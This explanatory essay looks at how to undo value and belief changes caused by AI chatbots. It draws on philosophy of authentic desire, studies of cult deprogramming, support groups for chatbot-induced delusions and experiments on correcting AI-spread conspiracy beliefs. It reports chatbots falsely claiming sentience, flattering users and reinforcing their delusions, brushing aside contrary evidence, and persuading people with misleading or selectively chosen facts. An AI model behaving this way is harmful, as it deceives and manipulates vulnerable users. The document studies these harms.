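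This argument could let outsiders dismiss the wishes of anyone who is content with little. Adapting can also be sensible, as when someone who can no longer run learns to love swimming. Elster responded by distinguishing the unnoticed process from deliberately reshaping one's own wants, which can be a free choice. He admitted that he had no general test for which wants are free, but he suggested a partial one. If a person could have done otherwise and knew it, a lack of alternatives can't explain what they want. So once Chiara has her own income and somewhere safe to live, a helper could ask her what kind of marriage she wants. If she still chose a traditional one, the helper would have less reason to doubt her.

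### Removing only what the AI added

Aiming for the value a person would have reached without the AI leaves ordinary change alone. If people of Dev's age who never used a chatbot changed in the same way, there is nothing to reverse. Carroll and colleagues define influence by the same comparison, saying that an AI system influences someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

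Kanwal and Tran turn the comparison into a limit. They would measure the gap between a person's expected preferences with the AI and under a chosen alternative, then cap both the gap at any one time and the total over time. Because the total adds up the gap at every step, even a small lasting change would eventually exceed the cap on the total. A steady gap of 2 points, measured weekly, would add up to 52 points in half a year. The alternative could be something other than life without AI, such as a human tutor in the case of a teaching program.

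We can only estimate what Ana would value without her chatbot, and the estimate needs an up-to-date comparison group. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which extends the work of Carroll and colleagues from one user to whole populations, notes that values also change between generations and after sudden changes in conditions. What Dev's grandparents valued at 23, for example, would be a poor guide to what Dev values.

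Even a perfect estimate would not help Chiara, who would probably still believe in obedience if she had never used a chatbot. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would be if nobody intervened is not enough when their existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction. A defender of this aim could instead ask what Chiara would value if she had learned about other ways of living from an honest source. But whoever chose that source would decide much of the answer.

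### Endorsement and its history

Ben's case is the best argument for letting people keep what they endorse. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between having a desire and wanting to be moved by it. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug but hates that desire, while a willing addict has the same craving and welcomes it. Frankfurt thought a desire belongs more fully to a person who endorses it. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's view that if someone wholeheartedly supports a desire that fits with the rest of their attitudes, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

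But manipulation can produce the endorsement too. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher levels of desire can't guarantee that a choice is someone's own, because indoctrination may have shaped those levels as well. Ana may approve of her harshness because the chatbot taught her to be proud of it. The same problem arises if we ask whether she approves of that approval. Frankfurt replied that a person can settle the question by committing to a desire without reservation, but a skilled manipulator could also produce that commitment.

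John Christman tried to solve this by examining how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's three conditions. The first is that the person did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. The second is that nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains the lack of resistance. The third is that the reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Mele welcomed Christman's later comment that the person should also be minimally rational in the present, since having reasoned well in the past doesn't guarantee that they reason well now.

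Ben might have resisted developing his concern for animals if he had known at the time that the farm stories were false, so the concern could fail Christman's original test. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, examines a later version based on whether the person is alienated from the desire. Ben could pass this version, because he knows where his concern came from and still regards it as his own. The later test suits a remedy better, since a helper can tell Ben the history and ask whether he still regards the concern as his own, but can only guess what he would have done years ago.

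Mele's own cases are more extreme. In one, an exceptionally kind woman wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer after someone alters her mind overnight. Mele argues that people in this position are not morally responsible for acting on their new values if the change was sudden and radical, they did not consent to it, and none of their remaining old values could lead them to act differently. Few changes caused by chatbots would meet those conditions, because such changes usually happen gradually and leave most of a person's values in place.

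Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, replies that others could reasonably blame such a woman for hurting someone, because she would be acting from real ill will, whatever its source. But both philosophers are discussing blame, and whether she needs help is a separate question. Ana may owe her neighbour an apology and still be entitled to know what the chatbot did to her.

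### When the old self and the new self disagree

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives another reason to be careful with endorsement. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends and relatives have all done it and say it is wonderful. Their enthusiasm is hard to interpret because becoming vampires may have changed what they enjoy. Some experiences teach people what something is like, as tasting durian does, while others also change their core preferences and values (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

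Ben's approval of his new value may be like the vampires' enthusiasm. But his earlier indifference to animals doesn't deserve more authority just because it came first, since he didn't yet know what it was like to care about them.

*Expecting the Unexpected* argues that people can often learn enough from similar experiences to estimate how much they would value a new one. Chiara could talk to women who have lived in both kinds of marriage, for example. This weakens the claim that she can't make an informed choice, but it doesn't settle whether her old or new preferences should count when they conflict.

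Dev's change has no single moment to examine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can change people gradually, without any single coffee or dinner transforming them. If Dev no longer recognises his 17-year-old self, that is not evidence that anyone manipulated him.

### Restoring the ability to reconsider

Mele offers some support for a remedy that doesn't aim at a particular value. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of values she didn't choose. She can shed any of them. Mele thinks that, if such a being is possible, her values could still be her own. Ana's ability to drop a value may therefore matter more than whether it has a perfect history.

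In practice, Ana would need accurate information, enough sleep, time away from the chatbot, and people who disagree with her and won't punish her for either answer. Kanwal and Tran similarly propose that when an AI system is unsure what a person really wants, it should preserve their ability to shape their own future.

The drawback is that Ana may reconsider and stay harsh, leaving the manipulation in effect. But insisting on a different result would require someone else to choose her values. This approach is also not completely neutral, because people who value obedience may see open questioning as harmful in itself. Still, Chiara could return to obedience after questioning it, whereas a remedy that trained her to obey would make questioning harder.

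### The helper is also a persuader

Anyone who helps Ana reconsider will also influence her. Sharma and colleagues cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who aimed to restore people's capacity to sense their own values and act on them. They warn that an AI risks disempowering a user when it replaces the user's value judgements with its own, even if it means well. A human helper can disempower Ana in the same way.

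Bob's case shows how payment could make this worse. A counsellor who earned a bonus whenever a client ended up satisfied could earn it by changing what satisfied the client. If Ana's family paid only for the return of the old Ana, the counsellor would have a reason to keep pushing Ana until she changed back. These risks lead to four rules.

**People should be able to consent in advance and still refuse later.** When Ana seals her baseline, she could add a note allowing her sister to ask a counsellor to show Ana the old answers and the chat logs if Ana's values seem to have changed. The chatbot can't have influenced a note she wrote before using it. But she should still be free to refuse when the time comes, because she has learned things since writing the note and has to live with the result.

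Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict. Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. As a compromise, the assistant could remind her of her reasons, wait a day, and then do as she asks. Ana's note could likewise justify an offer and a reminder, but not pressure or confinement. If she refuses to look, the counsellor could ask once more a month later and then stop. The note should also expire after a year or so unless she renews it. Otherwise, instructions that someone like Dev wrote at 17 could still apply to him at 23.

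The counsellor would first show Ana where the chatbot praised her for condemning people and called forgiveness complicity. Ana should also get the complete logs, because the counsellor could steer her by choosing which passages to show. She would then have a few weeks to think, and would rate her views again before anyone argued for forgiveness. If the counsellor argued straight away, nobody could tell whether a change came from learning about the manipulation or from the counsellor's persuasion. Even without any argument, disclosure could make Ana more lenient than she ever was, because corrections sometimes leave a belief weaker than it was before the manipulation, and because she might be angry at the chatbot.

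**Whoever helps Ana should have no stake in the result.** Her sister may want her to make up with the neighbour, and the chatbot company may want to show that it did no harm. A counsellor should receive the same fee whatever Ana decides. Nobody is neutral about forgiveness, so the counsellor should tell Ana their own view if she asks. They should also record the sessions so that she or someone she trusts can check them for pressure.

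**Ana and the counsellor should agree in advance when to stop.** They might settle on three sessions and a final set of ratings a month later. If they continued until she gave her old answer, a useless remedy could look successful, just as testing many beliefs at once produces false alarms. By the last session, Ana should understand what the chatbot did and be able to explain her old view in terms she would once have accepted. The counsellor should stop then even if she still thinks her neighbour was wrong to keep quiet.

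## Results of deprogramming, exit counselling and support groups

The counselling that Ana could accept or refuse has a precedent. From the 1970s, families trying to get relatives out of controversial religious groups paid for forced deprogramming, and later for voluntary exit counselling. In one survey, 63% of forced deprogrammings ended with the person staying out of the group, but nobody knows how many of them would have left anyway. Support groups now help people whose delusions grew out of conversations with chatbots. Some members have recovered, but searches have found no study that measures whether the support helped them recover.

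### How forced deprogramming worked

Ted Patrick, who worked for the governor of California, coined the word "deprogramming" in 1971, after members of a group called the Children of God tried to convert his son and nephew. He thought such groups had programmed their members, and that only force could get them thinking independently again. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes how deprogrammers grabbed the person, drove them to a place chosen in advance and kept them there. They sometimes restrained people who fought back or tried to escape, and some insulted the group's beliefs or leaders to provoke an emotional reaction. Over the following days they argued against the group's teachings, often with the help of former members, until the person renounced the group or got away.

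Stephen Kent is a sociologist, and Joseph Szimhart worked on more than 300 cases as a deprogrammer and exit counsellor. Szimhart estimates that fewer than 10% of his cases involved force. He stopped taking forced cases in 1991, partly because he was facing criminal charges over one in Idaho. He later won that case at trial. His experience makes their paper well informed but also gives him a reason to describe the practice favourably.

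Kent and Szimhart argue that sociologists exaggerated how violent deprogramming was. They cite a detailed study of a five-day deprogramming of a Hare Krishna member. The deprogrammers used force briefly at the start and rarely confronted the member after that. Kent and Szimhart believe this was common, but admit that nobody has figures.

Deprogrammers did abduct and confine adults, which was reason enough to object, but some of the evidence against them was forged. A manual instructing deprogrammers to withhold food and sleep from the people they held, and to have sex with them, circulated in several countries in 1976 and 1977. Kent and Szimhart attribute it to the Church of Scientology. The American Civil Liberties Union received the manual as a factual account, and it condemned deprogramming a month after a conference whose information booklet included the manual.

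### Why voluntary counselling replaced it

For a few years, American judges often gave parents custody orders. In 1977 a California appeals court overturned orders of this kind, and judges elsewhere became more cautious afterwards. Without a court order, seizing an adult was often legally kidnapping.

Lawsuits also made deprogramming expensive. In 1991 deprogrammers failed to change the mind of a young man named Jason Scott, who then sued them. He also sued the Cult Awareness Network, because one of its contact people had given his mother a deprogrammer's name. The judgment bankrupted the network. Some counsellors had earned degrees in psychology or social work and would have risked their professional standing by taking part in abductions.

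Deprogrammers had also begun to find that talking to people who were free to leave often worked just as well, and did less damage to the family if it failed. According to Kent and Szimhart, voluntary exit counselling had completely replaced the forced deprogramming of adults in North America by the mid-1990s.

Exit counselling usually starts with a worried relative. The counsellor teaches the family about the group and about methods of influence, and may work on problems in how the family communicates. The family then tries to persuade the member to meet the counsellor. If the member agrees, the discussions last several days and cover information that the group may have withheld. The member can leave at any time. Counsellors disagree about whether they should only provide information or also use techniques meant to change the member's mind. By 2002 they each charged about $500 to $750 a day,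 sometimes plus travel and lodging.

Deprogramming and exit counselling can be hard to tell apart. A family may surprise the member with the first meeting, and if it is held in a cabin in the woods, the member can't easily leave without a car.

Residential rehabilitation is for people who have already left their group. At the Wellspring centre in Ohio, clients typically stayed for two weeks and had four to six hours of counselling and workshops a day. Many of the staff were former members of such groups. Clients learned how thought reform works and how their own group had practised it, and they had time for rest, reading and swimming.

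### What a 63% success rate means

The 63% comes from the psychologist Michael Langone's 1984 survey of parents, which Kent and Szimhart summarise. Langone printed a questionnaire in a newsletter about cults that reached an estimated 1,500 parents of members, and 94 replied. They reported 62 forced deprogrammings, which took 8.5 days on average. In 23 cases the person went back to the group, though six of them later left. The other 39 people (63%) stayed out.

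Only about 6% of the parents replied, and those who did may have had unusual experiences. Ten of the 62 deprogrammings led to lawsuits, a share that Langone himself thought too high to be typical. Seven of the 54 parents who answered the question thought deprogramming had done more harm than leaving their child in the group, but the survey didn't ask the children.

Even if the 63% were exactly right, an investigator would have to subtract the share of people who would have left without deprogramming to find its effect. If 40% would have left anyway, deprogramming increased departures by 23 percentage points, and if 70% would have, it reduced them by 7 points. A reduction is possible because failed attempts can backfire. Kent and Szimhart report that people who escaped deprogramming often returned to their group more committed, since the abduction seemed to confirm the group's warnings about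 persecution.

The answer also depends on when the investigator counts the people who have left. About 60% of the people who joined the Unification Church through the London workshops left on their own within two years. If members left at a steady rate, nearly 4% of those remaining would leave each month. The table compares this with a constant deprogramming success rate of 63%.

| Time since the deprogramming | Would have left anyway | Apparent gain |
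|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 59 points |
| 6 months | 20% | 43 points |
| 1 year | 37% | 26 points |
| 2 years | 60% | 3 points |

On these assumptions, deprogramming would get many people out sooner, but after two years almost the same number would be out with or without it. Getting out sooner could still matter a great deal to someone whose group was beating them or taking their savings.

The steady rate is only a guide, and the people whose parents hired deprogrammers were not typical recruits. Some had stayed for years, so they may have been less likely than new members to leave on their own. Others may have been close to leaving when the deprogrammers arrived. Counting the six people who left later would raise the success rate to 73%, but the comparison should then also include everyone who would have left on their own over that longer period.

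Langone cautiously concluded from his figures that some members will never leave, some will leave without help, and some will respond to either counselling or force. There may also be people who would leave after a respectful conversation but stay out of anger if their parents abduct them. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind of person a family is dealing with.

### Other outcome studies

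Another widely cited success rate is 67%, from a 1984 study by Dubrow-Eichel, Dubrow-Eichel and Eisenberg at their own outpatient service in Philadelphia. Martin, Langone and colleagues (1992) describe it as covering 17 cases, but the original report has 19. The counsellors could determine the outcome in 15 of these and counted ten as successes, three of them only probable. The success rate would be 53% if all four unknown outcomes were failures and 74% if all were successes.

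They also defined success broadly. A client could succeed by leaving the group or by taking clear steps to deal with a more serious problem, such as entering treatment for drug abuse. The treatments ranged from a few family consultations to long-term psychotherapy, and some families hired outside deprogrammers as well. The result therefore doesn't show how well any one method worked.

In a larger survey, Conway and Siegelman (1982) questioned more than 400 former members of 48 groups, 71% of whom had been deprogrammed, voluntarily or by force. Those who had been deprogrammed reported needing 14 months of rehabilitation on average, compared with 24 months for the others. But the survey included only people who had left their groups, so it missed those whose deprogramming had failed, which could have made deprogramming look better than it was.

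Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979) studied 50 current and former members in four groups. Martin and colleagues cite this as one of several studies in which current members seemed psychologically normal, although some also found signs that members were presenting themselves too favourably. The result is evidence against the idea that members are generally too impaired to make decisions, but it doesn't show whether deprogramming works.

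The most detailed evidence on treatment after leaving comes from Martin and colleagues' own study of Wellspring. On arrival, 111 clients completed a standard questionnaire about personality and psychiatric symptoms, and 66 took it again about six months after the programme. On this questionnaire, the median score is 35 for people without psychiatric problems and 60 for psychiatric patients, and a score of 75 or more suggests a disorder.

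| Scale | Average on arrival | Average at follow-up | Scored 75 or more on arrival | Scored 75 or more at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on others | 72 | 52 | 58% | 28% |
| Anxiety | 74 | 59 | 52% | 27% |
| Persistent low mood | 69 | 55 | 48% | 25% |

These improvements are large, but the study has no untreated group that took the test twice. People who have just lost their friends, home and purpose may recover a good deal in six months without treatment. Martin and colleagues also gave the test, only once, to 13 former members who had attended a workshop instead of the residential programme. In that small group, people who had been out longer had lower dependence scores, which is consistent with natural recovery.

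Another problem is that 45 of the 111 clients didn't take the second test. Their scores on arrival were similar to the others', but they may have done worse afterwards. If none of them improved, the average fall in dependence across all clients was 12 points instead of 20.

Martin and colleagues argue that a real personality trait would not change so much after a two-week programme, so the groups must have made people dependent. The dependence was plausibly a temporary state, but it could have had other causes. For example, suddenly losing a whole community might make anyone lean on others for a while.

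The share of clients with high narcissism scores rose from 16% to 31%. The researchers interpret this as a sign of returning self-esteem, as in other treatment studies. They may be right, but researchers who count both rises and falls as improvement should specify beforehand which scales should rise and which should fall.

Martin and colleagues knew of only three earlier outcome studies. Besides the two from 1984, they cite a 1982 study by Spero, in which 51 of 65 former members completed psychotherapy and improved on several tests. No later study with a proper comparison group has turned up for any of these methods, so the evidence can't show whether deprogramming, exit counselling or rehabilitation works better than time and ordinary support.

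### Who shapes a former member's story

In 1981, the sociologist Trudy Solomon found that former members' attitudes reflected their contact with the anti-cult movement, the network of parents, counsellors and former members who opposed these groups. She argued that the movement became their new reference group, the people whose views they used as a guide. If so, someone who left a church and then spent months with its opponents might have adopted the opponents' account of what the church had done.

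Martin and colleagues reply that the attitudes may have led to the contact. People who leave a group with fond memories have little reason to join a network of its critics, so those who do join will be more hostile from the start. The movement may also help people recognise real mistreatment that they had no words for.

All of these explanations could be partly true, and a single survey after the fact can't separate them. Recording people's attitudes before their first contact with the movement would help. If they were equally hostile before and after, the contact didn't create the hostility.

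### Delusions in chat logs

A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. They often believe that they have made scientific discoveries or that a chatbot is conscious. Many of them call the experience a "spiral".

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately with the researchers' own on a sample they checked. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. These claims of sentience, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. They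 may keep people talking, or these subjects may come up only after people have talked for a long time.

Outside evidence did not always help. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims, but it dismissed them. If a relative sends such a person a good article, the chatbot will probably get a chance to reply to it. Moore and colleagues also found that many users went through repeated crises, which suggests that giving out a crisis line number isn't enough for everyone.

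The logs come from people who were willing to report harm, and the researchers left out those without signs of delusion, so the logs can't show how common delusions are among users. They also contain no diagnoses or later health outcomes, so they can't show who recovered or why. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

### The Human Line Project

Many of the people in that study came from a support group run by the Human Line Project. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, founded the project in 2025 after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital against their will. By 2026 it had over 300 members in two groups, one for people who had been through a spiral and one for friends and relatives, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

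According to Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, the group relies on listening and on members recognising themselves in one another's stories. Moderators first talk to each applicant by video, a rule they introduced after people in crisis joined and posted long, AI-written defences of their delusions. New members write an introduction and read other people's. They can join calls with their camera and microphone off until they feel ready to talk. If someone goes back to their delusion, moderators contact them to say they can return to the group.

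People who have recently left a spiral often want to talk through their old beliefs at length, which can be painful for someone whose marriage has just ended over similar beliefs. Relatives therefore have their own channel, although everyone can join a weekly call. Members also make art together, share pictures of their pets and remind one another to go outside. James, a moderator, values the group's disagreement and slow replies, which he didn't get from ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). The moderators say the group is no substitute for therapy.

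Solomon's question applies to this group too. New members learn to call their experience a spiral and to see it as something a chatbot did to them. Brisson campaigns for AI safety, and Allan Brooks, another moderator, is suing OpenAI. The group's explanation may well be right, and the chat logs support parts of it, but a member's agreement with it after months in the group is little additional evidence.

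### What members say ended their delusions

Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, believed that he and ChatGPT had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He warned government authorities, and began to doubt the discovery when nobody answered. He then asked Google's Gemini about the claims. It eventually told him they were impossible, and ChatGPT admitted this when he confronted it.

James stopped believing that he was rescuing a conscious chatbot from OpenAI when he read about Brooks in a newspaper. Chad Nicholls, an engineer, saw Brooks on television after spending six months on what he thought was a new way to teach AI empathy. Both men recognised ChatGPT's behaviour in Brooks's story. Another person's story may be easier to accept than a direct challenge, because nobody is telling the person that they are wrong.

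Failed predictions sometimes helped people stop believing, but one failure was not always enough. ChatGPT told Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, that her soulmate would meet her at a beach. When nobody came, she was distraught but kept believing. About a month later she waited at a bookshop for the same invented person, and that second disappointment ended the delusion.

Brisson and Brooks told Dupré they have the most success with people who have already started to doubt. They find spiritual delusions harder to shift than scientific ones, which can sometimes be disproved. Brooks said some people no longer need ChatGPT to sustain their delusion because they see it in everything. He gets as many emails from people who insist they were never deluded as from people like Nicholls.

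These stories suggest what to try, but they come almost entirely from people who recovered. Nobody knows how many others read the same articles or waited for the same kind of meeting and kept believing. People can also recover without the group. A man called Jim, whose story the Pulitzer Center published, had recovered from his crisis before he first read about the Human Line Project.

*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with nine people about how their spirals developed. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or grand theories. The researchers didn't test what helps people recover. They recruited from an online community of people who had been through such experiences, so their interviews have the same gap.

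### Current clinical advice

*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, warns that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The review adds that patients may mention using a chatbot without revealing what they told it. A doctor could therefore ask to see some of the conversations.

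*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, another review, recommends the usual medication and psychological therapy for psychosis. It also recommends help for the family, more social support, and lessons on how chatbots flatter people and reinforce delusions. The psychiatrist John Torous told CBS News that when users are growing attached to a chatbot, clearing its memory of them can make its replies less personal. He also suggests taking a break if the chatbot starts to seem sentient.

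Relatives have less guidance. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* says no handbook exists for these conversations and reports that mental health experts recommend approaching the person with compassion. This advice is sensible and unlikely to do harm, but it doesn't cover specifics, such as how a mother should answer when her son asks whether she believes him.

Ordinary treatment may also be harder while the person keeps talking to the chatbot. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose symptoms improved little after six weeks of antipsychotic medication. By then he was spending most evenings alone with an AI. The chatbot may have kept his delusions going, or his illness may have led him to withdraw and use it more. One case can't show which happened, but it gives doctors a good reason to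 ask about chatbot use when a treatment isn't working.

The advice specific to chatbots is mostly extrapolated from other conditions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, say only that their proposed strategies "may help mitigate risks". Searches of the medical database PubMed and a large collection of preprints found no study comparing people who received help for chatbot-related delusions with people who did not.

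The closest thing to outcome data comes from *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line Project. Eight reports (4%) mentioned recovery, and 30 mentioned ongoing symptoms. The 4% figure is not a reliable recovery rate, because the form for relatives asked about harm but not about recovery, and many people probably wrote while the crisis was fresh. The two clinicians who read each report also disagreed on whether it described a recovery in 22% of cases.

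### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether support groups help, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different kinds of help. Everyone in the trial should have ordinary medical care, including emergency treatment. One third would receive only that. Another third would also join a peer support group like the Human Line Project's, and the final third would also join a weekly social group that meets for the same number of hours but doesn't discuss AI. Brooks has said that human connection is the cure. If he is right, the social group might help as much as the support group.

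If 40% of people receiving ordinary care gave up their delusion within six months, compared with 63% of those in the peer group, researchers would need about 70 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one person in five dropped out, they would have to recruit about 88 per group, or 264 across three groups. Detecting a 7-point loss, from 70% to 63%, would take about 710 people per group even if nobody dropped out. A trial of 264 people would therefore probably miss a harm that small, though it could confirm the larger benefit.

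Researchers should measure how strongly people hold the particular belief, from 0 to 100, as well as their sleep, distress, work and relationships. The interviewers who do this shouldn't know which group of the study each person was in. Whether people stop using the chatbot should not be the main outcome, because some people keep their delusion after they stop, and one person Yang and colleagues interviewed had no intention of giving up chatbots, which were too useful for work. Deprogrammers used a similarly poor measure when they counted leaving a group as success, whatever happened to the person afterwards.

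Researchers should follow up after one month, six months, a year and two years, because a method that only speeds up recovery would look best at the start. Moderators have seen people relapse and return within days, so researchers should also count relapses between interviews. The results should include everyone who entered the trial, even people who left their group after one meeting. Otherwise researchers would repeat the mistake of surveying only those who got out. Offering the peer group to everybody after six months would be kinder, but it would end the comparison before researchers could measure longer-term effects.

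Researchers need to record harms as carefully as benefits, including suicidal thoughts, hospital stays, broken relationships and growing dependence on the helpers. Losing a delusion can be dangerous. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after he learned that his discovery was false, and described intense shame. A group that broke delusions quickly but left people alone afterwards could get good results on measures of belief and still do serious damage. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if participants in one group are clearly doing worse.

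People who are certain that their chatbot is conscious will rarely volunteer to have that belief treated. Researchers could run a separate trial with their relatives. Half the relatives would immediately learn how to keep in touch, listen, and respond to the delusion without endorsing it, and the other half would get the same training six months later. The relatives could report their own distress and whether they were still on speaking terms with the person, but researchers would need that person's consent to interview them or read their chats.

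## Correcting AI-induced beliefs and warning users

Mistaken beliefs that fall short of delusions are easier to study, because researchers can create them in an experiment and then try to correct them. With conspiracy theories, a detailed correction straight after the misleading conversation more than undid that conversation's average effect. Warnings made people less susceptible to persuasive chatbots, but didn't help when a biased AI suggested text for people's essays. None of these experiments corrected a belief that someone had held for two months, as Ana has.

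### Correction straight after the conversation

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only people whose initial rating was between 25 and 75. Half of them talked with a version of GPT-4o that argued for the theory, and the other half with one that argued against it. The table shows the average change in confidence.

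| Version of GPT-4o | People | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first experiment, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 before the conversation to 99 after it.

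Everyone the AI had tried to mislead then received a correction. They read a page explaining that some of what the AI had said was false, and answered questions to show that they had understood. A second AI then went through the false claims with them one by one. It could read the whole earlier conversation and the first AI's instructions, and the researchers had told it to teach critical thinking and not to judge the person.

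In the first experiment, the correction lowered average confidence by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered confidence by 14.6 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. These figures are not quite consistent with those in the table, probably because they come from separate statistical estimates.

The similar results in the first two experiments show that OpenAI's standard safeguards did little to stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories. In both experiments, people rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than those of the AI that argued against the theory, and their trust in AI rose more after talking with the misleading one. Someone in Ana's position may therefore see no reason to ask for a correction.

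### What the experiments leave open

The correction came minutes after the false claims, so nobody had time to repeat them to friends, read more about them or fall out with a neighbour over them. Ana has had two months to do all of this, and other things she has learned may now seem to support her suspicion.

Every misled participant received the correction, so no comparison group went without it. Belief probably wouldn't fade much in a few minutes, but participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, because they had just answered questions confirming that the AI had told them falsehoods. The design also can't separate the effect of learning about the deception from the effect of the detailed rebuttal.

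The second AI gave people new reasons to doubt the theory, so it could push their belief below its starting point while leaving some of the first AI's influence in place. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point, while those who were misled and then corrected ended 5.8 below. The gap was larger in the second experiment, at almost 10 points. If the correction had removed all of the first AI's influence, the two groups might have ended closer together. But this evidence is only suggestive, because the two kinds of conversation had different instructions and people could end the corrective one after a single message.

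The correction could also have failed for some people despite the averages. In the first experiment, about 8% of the misled group had moved by at least 40 points, and a fall of 17.7 points would not return them to their original level of belief. The misleading conversations also raised belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. After the correction, participants rated only the original theory again, so the experiments can't show whether the wider effect disappeared.

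### Telling the AI to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers told both versions of the AI to persuade people without lying or inventing evidence. The AI arguing against conspiracy theories was about as effective as before, but the one arguing for them had less than half its previous effect.

Part of the reason is that in about 15% of conversations the AI didn't properly argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue the other way. Confidence fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

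Costello and colleagues say that the effect in the remaining conversations was 67% smaller than in the second experiment, but based on their other figures, the reduction seems to have been about a third. The overall average was a rise of 4.8 points, so the remaining conversations must have raised confidence by about 8 points, which is 67% *of* the 11.9 points in the second experiment.

The instruction made the AI more accurate. An automated fact-checker gave its claims in favour of conspiracy theories an average score of 90 out of 100, compared with 77 in the second experiment. But the AI could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations where the AI promoted a theory, people's confidence in the theory rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments.

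Correcting only false statements could miss much of the influence. If Ana's chatbot told her about three test results that the company published late, she also needs to hear about the 400 it published on time.

### Warnings that failed when people were writing

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from telling people about an AI's bias. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays, some with an AI that, as they typed, suggested phrases favouring one side of the issue.

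*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point more favourable on a five-point scale (about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100) than people who wrote without help. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had less effect. About 30% of the people with the writing assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their attitudes shifted too.

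In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their views on the death penalty, voting rights for people with serious criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and wrote their essays weeks later. The researchers warned some of them about the AI's bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the change in attitudes, though the experiment could have missed a small benefit because the researchers divided the participants among several groups. Most people who saw the suggestions thought the AI was balanced and had not influenced them.

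### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is the amount of detail. Costello and colleagues' second AI rebutted particular claims, whereas the notices about the writing assistant disclosed its bias but didn't rebut its arguments. This may explain why telling people afterwards didn't help, but it can't fully explain why the advance warning failed, because a general warning has worked with chatbots.

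In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a one-paragraph warning on 3,208 Americans. It said that AI models can sound confident without being accurate, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. Participants then talked with a chatbot that usually argued against their view on housing or another political subject.

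The researchers estimate that the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), but that may be too high. When they averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people who saw no warning. The two methods weight topics and experiments differently, so the safest conclusion is that the warning helped but left at least half of the influence in place.

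Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no significant difference, so knowing an AI's exact goal may add little once someone knows that it could have one. But neither version of the warning rebutted any arguments, so the comparison can't show whether the amount of detail in a correction matters.

Another explanation is that facts are easier to correct than attitudes. Evidence can show that a court record doesn't exist, but it can't settle whether the death penalty is wrong. If the writing assistant made reasonable arguments for one side, there may have been nothing false to correct. Still, Orchinik and Rand's warning did reduce changes in political attitudes. None of these experiments tested whether a point-by-point reply can reverse a change in attitude after an AI has caused it.

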